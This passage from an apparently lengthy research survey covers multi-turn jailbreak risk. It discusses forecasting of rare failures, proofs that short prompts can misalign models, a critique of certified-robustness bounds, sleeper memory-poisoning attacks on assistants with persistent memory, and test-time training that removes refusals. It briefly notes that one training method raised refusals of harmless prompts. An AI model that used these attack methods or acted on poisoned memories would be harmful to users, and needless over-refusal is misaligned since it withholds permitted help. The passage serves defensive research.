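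To test this, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made each forecast using 100 to 1,000 queries and compared it with the actual worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

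These tests mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full replies and checked each for a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

Jones and colleagues also forecast aggregate risk, the chance that at least one reply shows the behaviour when each query gets a single reply. This risk can be high even when each query is very unlikely to elicit the behaviour. If 100,000 queries each have a 0.00001 probability of eliciting it, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

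Unlike a Clopper–Pearson interval, the forecast comes with no guarantee. It extrapolates from a line fitted to ten points, and the experiments tested it only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the sample. It also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model, which would break this assumption. They also warn that a tester who instead optimises for a failure may find one too rare to come up in practice, or miss a common one by searching in the wrong place.

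The experiments covered single queries. The same approach could work for whole conversations, because it needs only a random sample and an elicitation probability for each item in it, but it would take much more computation. Estimating the probability for 1,000 five-turn conversations from 100 runs each would take 500,000 messages, and 100 runs would often miss behaviour with an elicitation probability below 1%.

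## MTCR and worst-case bounds for a whole conversation

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Wolf, Avnery and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, no useful worst-case guarantee can cover attackers who can send any text they like, because some prompt always makes the model misbehave. MTCR (Multi-Turn Certified Robustness), published in August 2026, attempts a guarantee for a much smaller class of attackers, those who can change only a few characters in each message.

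### A prompt that always works

Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Their proof makes three assumptions about the model:

- Mixture: the model's distribution over text is P = αP− + (1 − α)P+, where P− is a badly behaved text generator, P+ is a well-behaved one, and α is greater than zero. Safety training makes α small.
- Consistency: P− has an average score of γ or lower, where γ is negative, whatever text comes before.
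- Distinguishability: a sentence written by P− is, on average, at least e^β times as likely under P− as under P+, however much text comes before. (The average is over logarithms.)

The mixture alone assumes almost nothing, because any distribution can be split into two parts. The result depends on the other two conditions. Each sentence from P− that the model reads multiplies the odds that it will continue like P− by about e^β. If α is one in a million and β is 5, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148, so the odds are about 3 to 1 after three sentences and nearly 500 to 1 after four.

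In general, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

With ε = 0.1, the example needs 3.5 sentences, so four are enough. Extra safety training that makes α a thousand times smaller raises the requirement by only 1.4 sentences. Generating 100 replies and returning the best-behaved one raises it by about one sentence.

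The paper's abstract claims this for any behaviour that has a finite probability, which goes further than the theorem. For example, a model could write a harmful sentence one time in a thousand, at random, regardless of the preceding text. Harm would have a non-zero probability, but no prompt could raise it. This model doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because the share of its output that a consistently bad generator could account for shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer. The theorem applies to models in which bad text makes further bad text more likely. Language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, so the assumption is reasonable, but nobody can verify it for a whole model.

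To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to show an undesired trait, such as disagreeableness, and used the copy as a stand-in for P−. They then fed its sentences to the ordinary chat model. The fitted curve predicted that about three sentences would be enough to change the chat model's behaviour, and the change did occur at about that length. A system prompt asking for good behaviour delayed it by about one sentence. The base model's β was about five times smaller than the chat model's, and Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to trigger.

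These results concern personality and opinions in a 2023 model, so they provide little evidence about dangerous instructions in a current one. The proof also shows only that a prompt exists, and an attacker needs a good imitation of P− to build it. The prompt might also exceed a real model's input limit, although a few sentences will fit within almost any limit.

*Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for an attacker whose rewording can shift the model's distribution of replies by at most a fixed amount. The attacker still succeeds with high probability unless the model's replies to harmful requests are concentrated in an extremely safe region. The paper counts a prompt as a jailbreak even if it has only a small chance of producing a harmful reply, because the attacker can resend it. If the chance is 1%, getting a harmful reply takes 100 tries on average.

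### What the argument implies for conversations

In a conversation, the model also reads its own replies. Early on, most of these come from P+, so they push the odds back towards good behaviour. Wolf and colleagues prove that a user can still misalign the model over several turns, but has to write more. Leaving out smaller terms, the amount of text that is enough is

single-prompt length + (β′/β) × total length of the model's replies

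where β′ limits how far, on average, one well-behaved sentence shifts the odds back. They estimated β at 20 and β′ at 30 for Llama 2, so each sentence the model writes costs the user about 1.5 sentences. If the model gives four replies of three sentences each, the user needs about 18 more sentences than he would in a single prompt.

This seems to conflict with Crescendo, which works by getting the model to talk, probably because the theorem assumes well-behaved replies. The answers that Crescendo draws out contain sensitive material and probably make harmful behaviour more likely. Crescendomation also deletes refusals, which would protect the model under this theory. The formula gives an amount of text that is sufficient for an attack, so shorter attacks may also work.

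### k-turn robustness

Liu and colleagues, who developed MTCR, limit which messages the attacker can send instead of limiting the prompt's length. Every state of the conversation has a reference message, and the attacker can send only messages within a few character edits of it. Liu and colleagues call this a state-adversarial Markov decision process, though that term normally describes an adversary who distorts what an agent observes, and here the adversary picks the user's messages.

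The k-turn robustness of a model, ρ(k), is the probability that the conversation is still safe after each of k turns, against the worst attacker in this class. Let p be the lowest probability of staying safe for one more turn, over all safe states and all allowed messages. Whatever the attacker does, each turn that starts in a safe state stays safe with probability at least p, so

ρ(k) ≥ p^k

With p = 0.95, this guarantees safety with probability 0.60 after 10 turns, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. A developer could promise 90% safety for only two turns. Promising it for 20 turns would require a p of about 0.995.

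The bound is exact for some systems. Liu and colleagues describe a memoryless system that draws a new random number between 0 and 1 at every turn and is safe at that turn if the number is at most p. The attacker's messages have no effect and the turns are independent, so the probability of staying safe for k turns is exactly p^k. Proving a better bound therefore requires further assumptions about the system. Wolf and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to this kind of system, because no prompt makes harm more likely, but with p = 0.95 a 20-turn conversation still goes wrong 64% of the time.

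### Modes

MTCR's first attempt to improve on p^k divides conversations into modes, or groups of similar states. In the experiments, Liu and colleagues converted 500 harmless conversations into numerical representations and clustered these into four groups. The bound uses the lowest probability of staying both safe and within the mode for one turn, for each mode, and the lowest probability of staying safe during each possible move between modes. It multiplies these probabilities along each path through the modes and takes the smallest product.

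Their example is a 20-turn conversation that changes mode three times. Each turn that stays in a mode is 98% safe and each turn that changes mode is 70% safe, so the bound is 0.98^17 × 0.7^3, or about 0.24. They compare this with a simple bound of p^20 with p = 0.9, or 0.12. These numbers can't describe the same system, because p is by definition the lowest probability over all messages, including those that change the mode. If a change is only 70% safe, p is at most 0.7, and 0.7^20 is 0.0008.

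That makes the improvement look much larger, but all of it depends on the attacker changing mode at most three times. If the attacker can change mode at every turn, and each change is 70% safe, the bound for the worst path falls back to 0.0008.

A better bound would account for how hard it is to reach the dangerous modes. Suppose ordinary conversation is 99.9% safe per turn, a weak mode is 90% safe per turn, and no allowed message has more than a 1% chance of moving the conversation from one to the other. Even if the conversation never leaves the weak mode once it gets there, it stays safe for 20 turns with probability at least 0.88. The MTCR formula gives only 0.13 because it uses the worst path, which enters the weak mode on the first turn, without accounting for how unlikely that is.

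### Safety persistence

The other improvement relies on a property called (α, β)-safety persistence (this α and β are unrelated to those above). The safety margin of a state is its distance from the unsafe region. A system has the property if, from any safe state and for any allowed message, with probability at least β the next state is safe and keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of the margin. Liu and colleagues prove that ρ(k) ≥ β^k, and present this as an improvement on p^k when β is greater than p.

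But β can't be greater than p, because staying safe and keeping the margin can't be more likely than staying safe alone. If the worst state stays safe 90% of the time, it can't do both more than 90% of the time. The theorem is true, but β^k is never better than p^k.

The paper's illustrations obscure this by using values of β greater than p, which is impossible. With β = 0.98, the persistence bound guarantees 90% safety for five turns, while with p = 0.9, the simple bound guarantees it for one. If p were also 0.98, the simple bound would guarantee it for five turns too. The claimed 21-fold improvement at 100 turns similarly compares a β of 0.98 with a per-turn rate of 0.95. The LLaMA-2 experiments gave estimates of 0.79 for β and 0.78 for p, an impossible order that must come from estimation error or from different samples.

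The final MTCR bound combines modes and persistence. Its formula simplifies to the bound for modes alone multiplied by β^τ, where τ is the number of mode changes on the path. Since β is at most 1, the combined bound can't be higher than the bound for modes alone if both use the same inputs. In the paper's results for LLaMA-2, it is higher at every length:

| Bound for LLaMA-2 | 5 turns | 10 turns | 15 turns | 20 turns |
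|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence only | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Modes only | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Combined | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Either the bounds were computed from different inputs or the code doesn't follow the theorem. The published algorithm doesn't show which. It gives modes that don't contain the starting state an initial value of zero and then repeatedly takes minimums, so with several separate modes the combined bound is always zero. Starting those modes at infinity would fix the error, but the reported figures can't have come from the algorithm as printed.

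### The reported bounds

Liu and colleagues applied MTCR to six models, all from 2024 or earlier, allowing edits of up to five characters. They compared the bounds with observed safety, the share of 100 test conversations that stayed safe at every turn. The table shows observed safety under the stronger of their two attacks, which, like Crescendo, escalates over several turns.

| Model | p^k, 5 turns | MTCR bound, 5 turns | Observed safety, 5 turns | MTCR bound, 10 turns | Observed safety, 10 turns |
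|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.55 | 78% | 0.32 | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.51 | 74% | 0.28 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.35 | 0.44 | 65% | 0.22 | 49% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.33 | 0.40 | 62% | 0.18 | 45% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.29 | 0.36 | 55% | 0.13 | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.22 | 0.28 | 46% | 0.08 | 30% |

The bound for LLaMA-2 at 20 turns is 0.02, which would guarantee almost nothing for a conversation of ordinary length even if every figure were sound. The best result in the table, 0.55 for GPT-4o, would still allow an attacker to succeed 45% of the time within five turns.

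Observed safety is higher than the bound in every row, and Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the bounds hold. It is weak confirmation, because observed safety depends on how good the attack is. One of their attacks makes random edits, and the escalating attack follows fixed scripts, with harmless filler turns to make longer conversations. Testing a worst-case bound would require searching for the worst allowed message, which neither attack does.

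The judge is also crude. By default it counts a reply as safe if it contains a refusal phrase, and as unsafe if it contains a word or phrase from a list and no refusal. The paper also understates its margin of error. It claims 95% intervals of at most five points either way with 100 trials, but if 66 of 100 conversations stay safe, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 56% to 75%.

The observed figures suggest that p^k may be too pessimistic for real models. Under random edits, LLaMA-2 stayed safe in 66% of five-turn conversations and 30% of 20-turn ones. If every block of five turns were equally risky, the 20-turn figure would be 0.66^4, or 19%. Conversations that survive the early turns seem safer than average, perhaps because the model resists some harmful requests much more reliably than others. A bound that used this could be much tighter, but proving it would require showing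 that an attacker can't pick the requests the model resists least reliably.

### Estimating a worst case from 100 samples

All the MTCR bounds depend on minimums over every state and every allowed message. Liu and colleagues estimated these minimums by sampling. For each mode, they took 100 randomly edited prompts and used the share of safe replies as the mode's safety. They estimated β in the same way from 100 pairs of states and messages, and used the lower end of a confidence interval.

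The share of random samples that are safe estimates average safety, which can be much higher than the minimum. Suppose one allowed edit in 1,000 always breaks the model and the others never do. The worst-case safety is zero, since an attacker can use that edit every time. A test of 100 random edits will miss it 90% of the time and give a safety estimate of 100%, or about 96% with the confidence correction. The correction accounts for sampling error in the average but not for the gap between the average and the minimum.

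Liu and colleagues name randomised smoothing as the technique for this step. It can turn averages into worst-case guarantees, but only for a modified system that combines the answers to many randomly altered copies of each input. The share of safe replies from an ordinary model doesn't carry the same guarantee, so the reported bounds are better read as estimates of safety under random edits than as certificates.

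The theorem also requires the modes to cover every safe state, but they leave a gap because Liu and colleagues drew each cluster's boundary at the 90th percentile of distances from its centre. About a tenth of the harmless conversations used to define the clusters lie outside their own cluster's boundary, and adversarial conversations may lie further out.

### Small edits and changes of meaning

Even if calculated perfectly, the bound would cover only small character edits, not attacks like Crescendo. Raising the limit from three characters to seven, still only about one word, lowers the five-turn bound for LLaMA-2 from 0.49 to 0.24.

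Liu and colleagues suggest that the framework could use another measure of distance, such as similarity in meaning, if it came with a matching worst-case guarantee for a single turn. That guarantee is hard to provide. Wolf and colleagues' argument suggests that once an attacker can write a few sentences of their own, the worst-case safety of a single turn, p, may be close to zero. If so, neither raising p to the power k nor dividing the conversation into modes will give a useful bound.

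### TRACE and the sum of per-turn risks

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, published in October 2026, try to reduce multi-turn risk by training the model. TRACE fine-tunes it on 400 harmful single-turn requests, each paired with a safe reply and a rejected one. The paper also bounds the risk of a whole conversation by adding up the risks of its turns:

R = P(reply 1 is unsafe) + P(reply 2 is unsafe) + ... + P(reply T is unsafe)

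The probability that at least one reply is unsafe is at most R, however the turns depend on one another. This bound is useful only when R is below 1. If each turn has a 5% risk, R is 0.5 after 10 turns and 1 after 20. R can also greatly overstate the risk. If one conversation in ten produces five harmful replies and the rest produce none, R is 0.5 although the attack succeeds only 10% of the time.

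R is an average over the conversations that one attack produces with the trained model, so it isn't a worst-case quantity. In this respect TRACE is closer to distributional certificates like those of C3LLM than to MTCR. TRACE has the advantage of placing no limit on how the messages can differ from a reference, but a stronger attack would need its own bound.

To connect R to the training, Li and colleagues prove that

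R ≤ [1 − c(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L

B is the total probability the original model would give to unsafe tokens in the contexts that the trained model reaches. The covered share c is the part of B in contexts that resemble a training example with the same harmful intent. Δ measures how strongly training suppressed the unsafe tokens in those examples, and ε measures how much of that effect is lost on the way to a real conversation. L is any increase in risk elsewhere. With c = 0.8, Δ = 3, ε = 0.5, B = 2 and L = 0, the bound is about 0.62. With B = 10 it is about 3.1, which is uninformative. Even perfect suppression in the covered contexts would leave it at 2, because a fifth of the risk lies in contexts that training didn't cover. Since B adds up risk over every token, it can easily exceed the number of turns.

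The covered share matters because training on single prompts does not by itself guarantee anything about longer conversations. Li and colleagues show this with two hypothetical models that behave identically on every training prompt, so their training losses are equal. In longer conversations, one model always complies with harmful requests and the other never does. Over T turns, R is T for the first model and 0 for the second.

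The paper doesn't estimate the covered share, the loss in transfer or the other terms of the bound for any model, so the theorem explains when this kind of training could work but doesn't show that it did. The evidence that it works comes from ordinary attack tests. Across five open models and seven multi-turn attacks, the average attack success rate was 29% with TRACE, against about 52% with the best competing training method on each model. The untrained Qwen-3.5-27B has the same seven multi-turn scores, to two decimal places, as the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, which looks like a copying error.

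X-Teaming still succeeded 54% of the time on average against models trained with TRACE, and 77% of the time on Qwen-3.5-9B. No valid upper bound for those attacks could be lower than their true success rates. The training also raised the share of harmless prompts that Llama-3.1-8B refused in a standard test from 5.5% to 17.2%.

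## Sleeper memory poisoning and attacks that span sessions

The attackers in the earlier sections talk to the model themselves, and a chatbot with fixed weights and no persistent memory keeps nothing from a conversation after it closes. If an assistant has persistent memory, an attacker can put a false claim in a web page, an email or a shared document that someone else's assistant reads, and benefit weeks later when the assistant acts on what it stored. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, call this sleeper memory poisoning. It is a delayed form of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads.

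### How persistent memory works

In assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model itself saves a memory by calling a tool. Other systems, such as Mem0, use a separate model that watches the conversation and decides what to keep. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways a write can happen:

- Instruction: some text tells the assistant to remember something, and it does.
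- Standing policy: the developer's instructions tell the assistant to save anything relevant, and the model judges what qualifies.
- Compaction: the conversation ends or gets too long, and the system summarises it into memory.
- Procedure: the assistant turns a task it has completed into a set of steps to reuse.

In a later session, some systems search for stored records close in meaning to the new request. Others use a second model to pick the relevant records, or load them all. The main model then reads these records alongside the request.

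A false note therefore remains after the session ends, just as the peanut-allergy note did, even if the user deletes the email that contained the claim. Dash and colleagues point out that current systems have no robust way to track where a record came from, so the model may treat a stranger's claim as something the user told it.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe a run of sessions with two equations:

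M(t) = U(M(t−1), session t)

c(t) = ρ(M(t−1), x(t))

M(t) is the memory after session t, U is whatever process the system uses to write to memory, x(t) is the user's request, and ρ selects the records c(t) that the model sees with that request. The attacker changes one tool result, such as the text of an email, in one session and does nothing afterwards, so the attack can affect later sessions only through M. The model's weights do not change in any of these experiments.

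### Writing, retrieving and acting

A sleeper attack succeeds only if the assistant writes the false record, retrieves it later and acts on it:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

Pulipaka and colleagues measured each rate for six models. They assumed an attacker who can't see the model's weights, its instructions or the user's memory, and who isn't present in the later session. They paired documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with false records the attacker wanted stored. Of the 700 pairs, 500 were meant to change what the assistant says, for example by inventing a preference for a brand, and 200 were meant to change what it does with tools.

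One language model proposed wording for the attack, and another explained each failure. The search kept wording that worked across many documents and false records. A judge counted a write only if the stored record preserved the intended meaning.

When the model managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false records meant to influence what it says, and Kimi K2.6 stored 95%. The full attack succeeds less often than these rates suggest, because the other two steps can fail. For GPT-5.5, on later requests related to the record, multiplying the rates for all three steps gives 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54, or about 50%.

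The next table covers the records aimed at what the assistant does, again for related requests. The last column multiplies the other three.

| Model | Written | Retrieved | Acted on | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 67% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 57% |
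| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 4% |

The paper's end-to-end rates for these tasks range from 3% to 66%, so the product is at least 13 points too high for GPT-5.4. One possible reason is that the researchers measured the later steps on a sample of 400 false records they had placed directly in memory, rather than only on records each model had stored. They did this so that models that rarely store false records still got enough tests. If the records that are easiest to store are harder to act on, the product will be too high.

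The paper's headline finding is that retrieved records led to the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of cases (the "acted on" column). This applies only to related requests. On unrelated requests, the models retrieved only 13–18% of the records and acted on 6–17% of those they retrieved.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the safest model here because it usually refuses to store the poisoned record. Once the record is in its memory, the model still acts on it 60% of the time. It also stored records aimed at what it says much more often, 64.2% of the time. On the public Claude website, 24 of 25 attacks worked, but the researchers had picked attacks that were already successful. The set-up also matters, as GPT-5.5 stored the record less often when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini.

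### Results by memory system

Pulipaka and colleagues tested one later session per record. Yang and colleagues followed the poison through 155 multi-session runs built from office tasks such as sorting email and making bank payments. Each task is a session that starts with an empty conversation and whatever the memory system retrieves. The attacker's goals were mild, such as recommending a particular hotel or sending $10 to an account.

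The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 runs that stay within one kind of work. The poison was in the first session, and the researchers had optimised its wording for each memory system. "Tasks affected" is the share of all later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, and "runs affected" is the share of runs in which this happened at least once.

| Memory system | Poison stored | Tasks that retrieved it | Acted on, if retrieved | Tasks affected | Runs affected |
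|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 64.1% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% | 66.7% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 29.3% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 30.6% | 30.4% | 9.3% | 30.1% |

Graphiti always stored the poison but seldom retrieved it. It keeps a full record of each session but retrieves only short facts extracted from that record, and the poison often isn't among them. Letta loads its core memory into every session, so poison that gets in there influences almost everything that follows. This probably explains why Letta has nearly as many affected tasks as affected runs.

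The results also depended on the model. With GPT-5.4 mini, Letta's rate fell to 4.9% of tasks and Memora's rose to 48.7%. Graphiti had the lowest rate with all four models tested.

Poison can also spread, because when the agent carries out the attacker's instruction, the system's record of that session may contain a new copy of the instruction. Optimised wording made this more common, raising the share of poisoned retrievals that included a later copy from 23% to 54% in Letta. In those cases, deleting the original record would not have removed all the poison. The researchers kept retrieved notes out of what each session saved to memory, so a system that saves everything the model has read might spread the poison faster.

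A fuller memory weakened the attack. In 31 runs that mixed different kinds of work, the researchers first loaded about 48 ordinary conversations into memory, and the share of tasks affected fell to 5.3% for Memora, 4.7% for A-MEM and zero for Letta. Even so, 45% of Memora's runs were affected at least once, because a run had about 21 later tasks on average. If every task had an independent 5.3% chance of being affected, about 59% of runs of these lengths would be affected at least once. The real figure is lower because the successful attacks cluster in some runs.

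### Eager memory

Dash and colleagues compared two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, running the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. Hermes writes to memory more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves records only when the agent decides to search for them.

Hermes stored the poison in 66.7% of tests and OpenClaw in 34.3%. Once stored, the poison influenced a later session 64.7% of the time on Hermes and 17.4% on OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each of the five attack types that apply to both agents, and averaging the results, gives a combined rate of about 44% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw. Hermes writes to memory more readily, which roughly doubles the risk, and its more frequent retrieval accounts for most of the rest of the gap.

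Measuring only how often an attack's record is stored can also mislead. On OpenClaw, an attack that waits for an ordinary user reply such as "yes" got its record stored 67.9% of the time, against 18.3% for a direct instruction to remember. But the direct instruction's records were much more likely to have an effect later, so the two attacks succeeded overall about 9% and 8% of the time, respectively.

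The researchers conclude that the memory habits that improve an agent's performance on long tasks also make it easier to poison. Their experiments support only the claim about poisoning, because they didn't measure how well the agents performed ordinary tasks. The two agents also differ in many ways besides their memory, and the comparison uses a single model.

### Realistic attackers and realistic memory

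Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) argue in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that earlier studies assumed conditions too favourable to the attacker. AgentPoison (2024) requires the attacker to write directly to the memory store. MINJA (2025) requires the attacker to chat with the victim's agent, which would normally take the victim's password. Zombie Agents works only if the system stores the same text hundreds of times, so removing duplicates would defeat it.

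Their own attacker can only send emails and calendar invitations. They tested 16 scenarios on five memory systems with four language models, starting each test with memories from one simulated working week. The systems stored the false information about 98% of the time, and the agents acted on it about 60% of the time. So a weaker attacker can still succeed often. But one week of memories is a small store, and MemoryDojo suggests that a larger one would lower the success rate.

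Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, object to a different assumption, that the system stores text exactly as it arrives. Many memory systems instead extract a few facts and rewrite them. Wang and colleagues' adapted version of AgentPoison succeeded 72% of the time on a personal assistant that stored everything word for word, but 2% of the time on the same assistant with Mem0. MINJA's success rate fell from 45% to 3%.

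Their own attack reached 95% with Mem0. It ties the false claim to a trigger phrase so that extraction is likely to keep the two together, and the record stays dormant until a later request contains the phrase. This makes the attack less sensitive to crowding by other records. One poisoned record among 7,000 ordinary ones was still the top search result more than 95% of the time. However, the phrase has to appear in a later session, so the attacker must plant it a second time, guess what the user will type, or have access to the agent himself.

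### How far the attackers search

These attackers mostly search over wording. Pulipaka et al. and Torres et al. also rewrite the false record to resemble the requests a user is likely to make later, so that the memory system retrieves it. Wang et al. optimise the trigger phrase. Dash et al. use six fixed types of attack and don't search.

The search in *MemoryDojo* comes closest to covering whole histories. An optimising model proposes wording for the poison, tries it on practice runs of several sessions, and gets feedback on whether the poison was lost when memory was written, never retrieved, or retrieved and ignored. It keeps the wording that affects the most later tasks, as long as the agent still does its ordinary work. The score therefore depends on many sessions, but the attacker can insert text only once, normally in the first session.

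When the researchers moved the insertion to the middle of the run, the share of tasks affected fell from 46.3% to 6.7% for Letta and from 44.0% to 31.9% for A-MEM, but rose slightly for Mem0. A test with a fixed insertion point can therefore miss the worst timing for a given system. Wang and colleagues varied the number of poisoned records from one to four and found that one was nearly always enough for their attack. None of the five studies let an attacker choose the timing, the number of insertions or the order of sessions.

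Searching over when to insert the poison would take fairly little compute. In a 60-session run, a single insertion can go in any of the first 59 sessions and still leave a later one. Two insertions can be placed in 1,711 ways and three in 32,509. Searching over the order of the user's tasks is much harder, since even ten different tasks can come in 3.6 million orders. An outside attacker doesn't choose that order, but a tester who wants to find the worst case would have to vary it, because the tasks before and after an insertion affect whether the poison survives.

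Huang and colleagues explored the turns of a conversation as a tree. A tester can also do this with sessions by saving a copy of the memory store and restoring it before trying another branch. Torres and colleagues already restore a saved copy before each scenario, though they don't use it to search.

### Defences and what they cost

Yang and colleagues leave defences to future work. The other four studies tested several defences, and the table shows how well the attacks still worked and how each defence affected ordinary use. The studies use different measures, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

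| Defence | What got through | Cost to ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised instructions not to save memories from outside text (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Stored: 1.2% on GPT-5.5, 6.2% on Kimi K2.6 | None found when users asked the assistant to save something |
| PromptArmor, a language model that screens incoming text (Dash and colleagues) | Undetected: 32% | Flagged 1% of harmless inputs |
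| AM-Sentry, strictest version, which screens both writes and retrievals (Torres and colleagues) | Acted on: under 12% on average, or 20% with Llama 3.1 8B | Answer scores mostly 0.01–0.04 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Discarding records with unusual wording, strictest setting (Wang and colleagues) | Acted on: 40% | Accuracy 71%, against 86% at the loosest setting |
| Paraphrasing records and requests (Wang and colleagues) | Acted on: 77–89% | Accuracy 76–82% |

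The optimised instructions work very well at first, but they protect some assistants less well once the attacker adapts. When Pulipaka and colleagues reran their search against the defended assistants, the share of false records stored rose from 1.2% to 15.2% on GPT-5.5 and from 6.2% to 64.6% on Kimi K2.6. It stayed at zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another defence, which marks outside text as untrusted, remained effective on Kimi but let 78.8% of false records into DeepSeek's memory.

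Even these tests probably understate the risk, because the new search sometimes did worse than the old one. It scored 67.4% against DeepSeek with the marking defence. A real attacker could keep the older wording, so the higher of the two scores is the better estimate.

PromptArmor's average combines very different results for different kinds of attack. It missed about 16% of attacks that contain an explicit command or a similar pattern, but 57.5% of those that present the poison as a plausible fact or a record of past work. Torres and colleagues found the same pattern with their own emails, where PromptArmor missed 15% of those written as orders and 94% of those written as polite information. Memory systems are built to store facts, and a filter that looks for commands will miss false statements of fact.

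AM-Sentry tries to judge the record itself. In its middle setting, a language model scores each candidate from 0 to 1 for how useful it is (u), how reliable it is (r), how well it can identify a trusted source (o) and how much the type of content could steer the agent (t). The system then computes

usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t × (1 − o)

and saves the record if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction from an untrusted email has t = 1 and o = 0.2, so its vulnerability is 0.8 and the system rejects it. Contact details have t = 0.1, so their vulnerability can never exceed 0.1, whoever sent them. But a false change of a colleague's email address is the researchers' own example of an attack. The weights are hand-picked, as they acknowledge, and this setting admitted most of the malicious records.

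In the strictest setting, one model checks whether a record could redirect communications or leak information, and a second model checks the first for signs of manipulation. This setting admitted an average of 15% of malicious records across three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the figures with the retrieval screen added. Torres and colleagues tested only attackers who didn't know about the defence, so it isn't clear that AM-Sentry would hold up better than the optimised instructions did.

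Which model writes the memories may matter as much as any filter. When Claude Opus 4.6 only answered from memories that another system had written, Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded 88% of the time. When Opus ran the Hermes agent and also decided what to store, the attack succeeded 12% of the time. Opus stored the poisoned record in 20% of tests, so it acted on about 60% of the poisoned records it stored, the same share as Sonnet 4.6 in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues. Both models are much better at rejecting a suspicious claim before saving it than after it is in their memory.

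## Test-time training and weights that change within a request

Unlike the memory attacks, test-time training changes the model's weights. Usually, the model takes a few gradient steps on data related to the request, answers with the altered weights, and then returns to the original ones. Researchers have used this to improve performance on hard reasoning problems and on tasks with only a few examples.

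Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, write the adaptation step as

θ′ = T(θ, D; λ)

Here θ stands for the released weights, D for the adaptation data, λ for settings such as the number of steps, and θ′ for the temporary weights. Developers normally train and test θ for safety, but θ′ produces the user's reply.

### Searching over prompts and training data together

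An attacker can now choose a prompt x and also some of the adaptation data, ψ. The goal is to find the pair that makes a harmful reply y most likely:

maximise log p(y | x; θ′) over x and ψ, where θ′ = T(θ, (x, ψ); λ)

Each candidate pair of prompt and examples produces a different model, so testing a pair requires running the training step as well as the query. An attacker who can choose one of 100 prompts and any five of 100 examples has 100 × 75,287,520, or about 7.5 billion, combinations.

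Antonelli and colleagues leave the full search to future work. In their main tests they kept the harmful request as it was, and took the adaptation data from a public dataset without optimising it. Their success rates therefore show what an attacker gets with hardly any searching. They distinguish three threat models by what the user controls:

- Prompt only. The provider trains the model to predict the user's own prompt. This doesn't teach the model to comply with anything, but the researchers suspect that refusal training is superficial enough for even a small weight change to disturb it.
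- A few examples. The user supplies some sample requests, each with the beginning of a reply. If the samples show a model agreeing to harmful requests, it learns to agree and carries this over to requests it hasn't seen.
- A target for the reply. The user supplies the opening of the reply they want, and training makes that opening more likely. A model that starts by agreeing tends to continue into the harmful content.

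### Results on seven models

The researchers sampled ten replies to each of 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. The table shows ASR@10, in percent, after updates with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on (an adapter) instead of the full set of weights. Each figure is the best of four runs with different numbers of training steps.

| Model | No training | Prompt only | A few examples | Target for the reply |
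|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10 | 8 | 96 | 90 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 22 | 98 | 88 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 | 8 | 94 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 26 | 100 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 38 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 16 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 2 | 78 | 96 |
| Average | 4 | 17 | 95 | 93 |

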